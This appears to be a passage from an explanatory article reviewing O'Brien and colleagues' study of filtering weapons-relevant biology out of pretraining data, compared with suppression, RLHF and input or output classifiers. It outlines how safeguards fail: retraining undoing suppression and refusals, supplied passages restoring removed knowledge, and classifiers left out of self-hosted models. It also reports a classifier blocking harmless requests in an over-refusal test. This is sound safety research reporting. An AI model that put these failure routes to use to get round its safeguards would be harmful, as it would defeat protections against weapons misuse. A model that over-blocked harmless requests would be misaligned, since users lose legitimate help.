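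The team measured the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice test on biology relevant to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could answer without reading the question. They also made a second version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to damage their general knowledge.

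A model with a low score could lack the knowledge, or it could have the knowledge but be trained not to show it. To tell these apart, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on unrelated encyclopaedia text. A method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't rise. The filtered models also withstood over ten times as much deliberate retraining on the missing subject as models treated with earlier methods.

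This is good evidence that filtering removes knowledge and that suppression leaves it in the model. It is less direct evidence about RLHF, which works differently from the suppression method. But O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" around them. That agrees with OpenAI's finding that base GPT-4 and the RLHF version did equally well on exams.

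#### What filtering can't do

A model can still use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the test, so a chatbot with web search could recover some of what filtering had removed. The researchers point out that such a chatbot would probably give users little extra help, because users could do the same search themselves. That argument is weaker for beginners who don't know what to search for.

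Adding the suppression method made the filtered models much worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Two other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data, and some of their models became easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. If they are right, it would do little against fraud, because writing a scam email takes much the same skills as writing a business letter. It is even less likely to fix bias, which can come from ordinary text.

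The downsides of filtering are uncertain. The models were small and had no chat training, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out an attack. Removing 8% of the documents might cause damage that standard tests don't detect. A developer who discovers a missed subject after pretraining would have to start again to filter it out. Legitimate researchers also lose access to the knowledge, though O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could give trusted users a separate database.

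### Separate classifiers

A separate classifier can check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. It can block harmful text, but it doesn't change what the model knows or how it would answer. Developers can update the classifier without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues write that classifiers on requests can greatly reduce the success of attacks but are unlikely to stop all of them.

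Like a refusing model, a classifier can let harmful requests through or block harmless ones. The filter on Claude Opus 5 blocked harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. A classifier also adds computation to every request it checks. Combining it with refusal training can still help if the two don't miss the same requests, but two systems trained on similar examples may well miss the same ones.

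Classifiers protect a model only while the developer controls access to it. People who download a model and run it themselves can leave the classifier out, and further training can undo the model's refusals. Knowledge that the model never learned is harder to add later, but filtering the training data excludes only the subjects that the developer thought to filter.
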